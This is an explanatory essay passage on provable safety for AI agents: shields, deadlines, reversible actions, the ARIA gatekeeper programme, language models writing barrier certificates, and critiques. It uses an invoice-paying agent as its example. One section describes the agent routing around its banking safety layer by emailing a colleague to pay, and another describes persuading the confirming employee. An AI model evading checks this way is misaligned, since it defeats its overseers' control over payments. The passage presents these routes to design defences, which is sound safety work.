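However, the shield cannot make the agent go to the goal. The proof assumes that an agent that keeps returning to a state will eventually try every action allowed there, but it sets no limit on the number of steps. An agent could wait until next year to call the supplier and still satisfy the assumption.

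Engineers can add a deadline by including the date in the state and counting a missed delivery as a bad state. Suppose the supplier will stop an essential delivery unless it receives payment by Sunday, and it answers its phone only until Friday at five. If the agent hasn't confirmed the payment with the supplier by then, no action is safe, because paying may send the money to a fraudster and waiting may stop the delivery. A shield that looks ahead treats Friday evening without a confirmation as unsafe, so it must make the agent call before then. If the supplier might not answer, the shield may be unable to guarantee safety even on Monday.

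Reversible actions can create a safe option where none existed. The bank could hold each transfer to a new account for two days, during which an employee can cancel it. The agent can then schedule the payment while someone investigates. If 2% of these transfers are fraudulent and employees catch 90% of the fraud in time, 0.2% of transfers still go to a fraudster. The hold takes employees' time and slows payments, so the agent must schedule the urgent one by Friday for it to arrive on Sunday. AgentSpec's requests for confirmation create a similar pause.

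A chat model rarely needs such an option, since it can stop writing. But its text is reversible only until the user copies it.

### Actions that go around the layer

A safety layer on the banking tool checks only transfers made through that tool. The agent could email a colleague to say that it has checked invoice 114 and that the invoice needs to be paid today. If the colleague pays it, the money leaves the company without the layer checking the transfer.

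If an agent emails someone who then makes a payment, an MDP treats the payment as part of the environment's response to the email. A sound model of the environment must therefore include the possibility that any message to someone with access to the bank leads to a payment, and the shield must check those messages too. The same problem applies to everything a chat model writes, because it affects the world only through the people who read its text.

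The company can close this route by requiring both employees and the agent to make all payments through the layer. It can also give the agent a few narrow tools instead of a general-purpose terminal, because a program can check only the text of a terminal command, as with the Tether rules. Each restriction makes the guarantee more complete but also makes the agent less useful.

### The gatekeeper proposal

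Several of these repairs require a better model of the world than engineers usually have. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building such models. Its framework has three parts: a world model that predicts what an AI system's output would cause, a safety specification that defines which results are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the output against both.

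ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, started a programme based on this idea. The programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), calls the checking system a gatekeeper. Dalrymple argues that tests of AI systems cover a limited set of prompts, and that finding no problems with those prompts gives little confidence about the rest. He would prefer a bound on the probability of harm that holds for every plausible starting condition.

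Writing a world model by hand would take too long, so AI systems would do much of the work:

1. Language models help experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, and a specification of what is safe in it. Teams of people audit the model.
2. Other models search for a proof that an AI system meets the specification. They produce a certificate, which a small program can check without trusting the models that wrote it.
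3. Developers train the AI system into a form that makes such proofs easier.

For the invoice agent, the model would have to cover suppliers, fraudsters, employees and banks. A specification might require that the agent have at most a 0.1% chance of paying a fraudster. The first demonstrations chosen in the thesis were easier, such as balancing an electricity grid and managing a supply chain. Dalrymple also hoped that if the programme showed such guarantees to be feasible and profitable, governments might agree to use the most capable AI only inside systems that have them.

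### What the programme changed

ARIA announced in November 2025 that its Safeguarded AI programme had stopped selecting a team for its machine-learning work, shortly before applications were due to close (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). Dalrymple had found every leading model of the past year more capable than he expected. He now thought that general models would soon acquire many of the abilities the programme needed, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants anyway.

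The programme put more effort into its toolkit for writing and checking proofs. The toolkit was originally for controlling physical systems, and ARIA extended it to software, computer hardware and groups of AI agents. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall with a proof of correctness that would protect the internet connections of power grids and air traffic control. He expected results sooner from information technology, where feedback is faster.

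In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme's second thesis, Ammann reports that £18 million originally meant for machine learning went to these tools. She also writes that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore aims instead to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

Software is also where a shield's assumptions hold best, because the relevant state is in the computer's memory and the code determines how it changes. Ammann cites an earlier American military programme in which verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Proving such components correct used to take far more work as systems grew, and she hopes that AI can reduce that work. Controlling physical systems remains a later goal. In some cases this would involve a main controller, a monitor and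 a backup controller, as in the Simplex architecture.

### Language models that write barrier functions

There is some evidence from control theory that language models can write safety proofs. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 problems that each specify equations of motion, a starting region and an unsafe region. The language model has to write a barrier function that proves the system never gets from the starting region to the unsafe one. In 68 of the problems, it also has to write the controller.

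The procedure starts by looking up a similar problem with a known solution. The language model then proposes a function, and a program tests it at 5,000 sample points. If the function passes, a solver tries to prove that no counterexample exists anywhere. If either check fails, the language model revises its proposal. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 problems from a single prompt and 90 with this procedure, while GPT-4o went from 17 to 46. The language model can make many mistakes without endangering anyone, because the solver checks the final answer.

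The solvers handle some functions poorly, such as cosines, and the BarrierBench procedure sometimes replaces these with approximations. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original problem and adds a second kind of check for when the solvers fail. A language model writes a proof in the language Lean, and a small trusted program checks every step.

One of their examples has two state variables, x₁ and x₂. The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must stay out of a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The language model proposed the barrier function

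W = 1 − x₁² − x₂²

which is positive inside a circle of radius 1 and negative outside. The starting region lies inside the circle. The nearest unsafe point is about 1.83 from the origin, so the unsafe region lies outside. It remains to show that the system can't cross the circle. The equations contain a cosine and the variables have no fixed limits, so only one of the four solvers could take this part, and it ran out of time. The language model's first two Lean proofs failed. Its third showed that W increases at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle, which pushes the system back inside.

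The method verified 81 of 105 problems (77.1%), compared with 60% for a single proposal without feedback. Solvers alone left 22 of the 81 functions unresolved. In another approach, *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (2026) fine-tunes a language model to write such functions.

In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) say that barrier functions written by language models are unreliable, and that two functions can meet the same safety requirement yet make a car drive very differently. They use language models only to translate a user's instructions into a safe region and settings for a program that estimates road conditions. A separate calculation then restricts the car's actions. In one simulation, the user wrongly claimed that an icy road was dry. The language models set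 the initial friction estimate at 0.82 to 0.90, but measurements lowered it to about 0.35, and the car stayed safe in 94% to 100% of runs.

An invoice agent has no comparable instrument for measuring a supplier's honesty. It also has no equations of motion, whereas all of these methods start with equations that are complete or lack only a few measured numbers. The experiments so far show that language models can help find proofs about a model, but not that they can write a correct model of suppliers and fraudsters.

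### Proofs about a model, not about the world

Dickson's main objection to the gatekeeper proposal is that a proof applies only to a set of symbols. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to rule out certain failures in the landing software, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%.

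Dickson also doubts that anyone will soon be able to model the harm a new DNA sequence could do, and he suspects that misinformation from a chatbot is even harder to model. The chatbot's answer may end up in a political speech or in an email to anyone in the world, so the engineers don't know whose minds to include in the model.

Hatfield-Dodds writes in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a language model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. A gatekeeper can partly avoid this problem by checking the system's outputs instead of proving properties of its weights, but it still needs a model of what those outputs cause.

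*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by one of the proposal's authors that does not speak for all of them, agrees that the guarantees concern a model of the world. But it argues that a model can be vague and still be correct. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Engineers can also monitor the system while it runs and switch to a more cautious controller when observations don't fit the model. The post adds that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least written down where people can examine them. Similarly, Ammann's second thesis is that once machines check the proofs, people have to concentrate on auditing the specifications and assumptions.

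For the invoice agent, a vague model could leave open whether any sender is honest. The £5,000 rule would still hold as long as the bank's software works and the agent has no other way to pay. A monitor could also help. If the company normally receives three announcements of new accounts a month and ten arrive in a day, the agent could switch to preparing payments for an employee to approve. But the monitor would classify a single well-written fraudulent email as normal.

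Critics doubt that such vague models can be both correct and useful. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one reader calls the idea "risible". The reader likes the monitor, but argues that it would be pointless if there were a guarantee. This argument is weak, because the guarantee depends on the model being correct, and the monitor checks for signs that it isn't.

The first question is harder to answer when people are part of the system. Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would write a cautious but correct model of human psychology. Suppose the invoice agent can write to the employee who confirms new accounts. Nobody can prove a limit on what a persuasive email might make that employee believe, so a correct model has to allow for the employee confirming any account. The confirmation then adds nothing to the guarantee.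 The £5,000 limit still contributes to it, because the limit depends only on amounts, dates and account numbers, which the banking software records.
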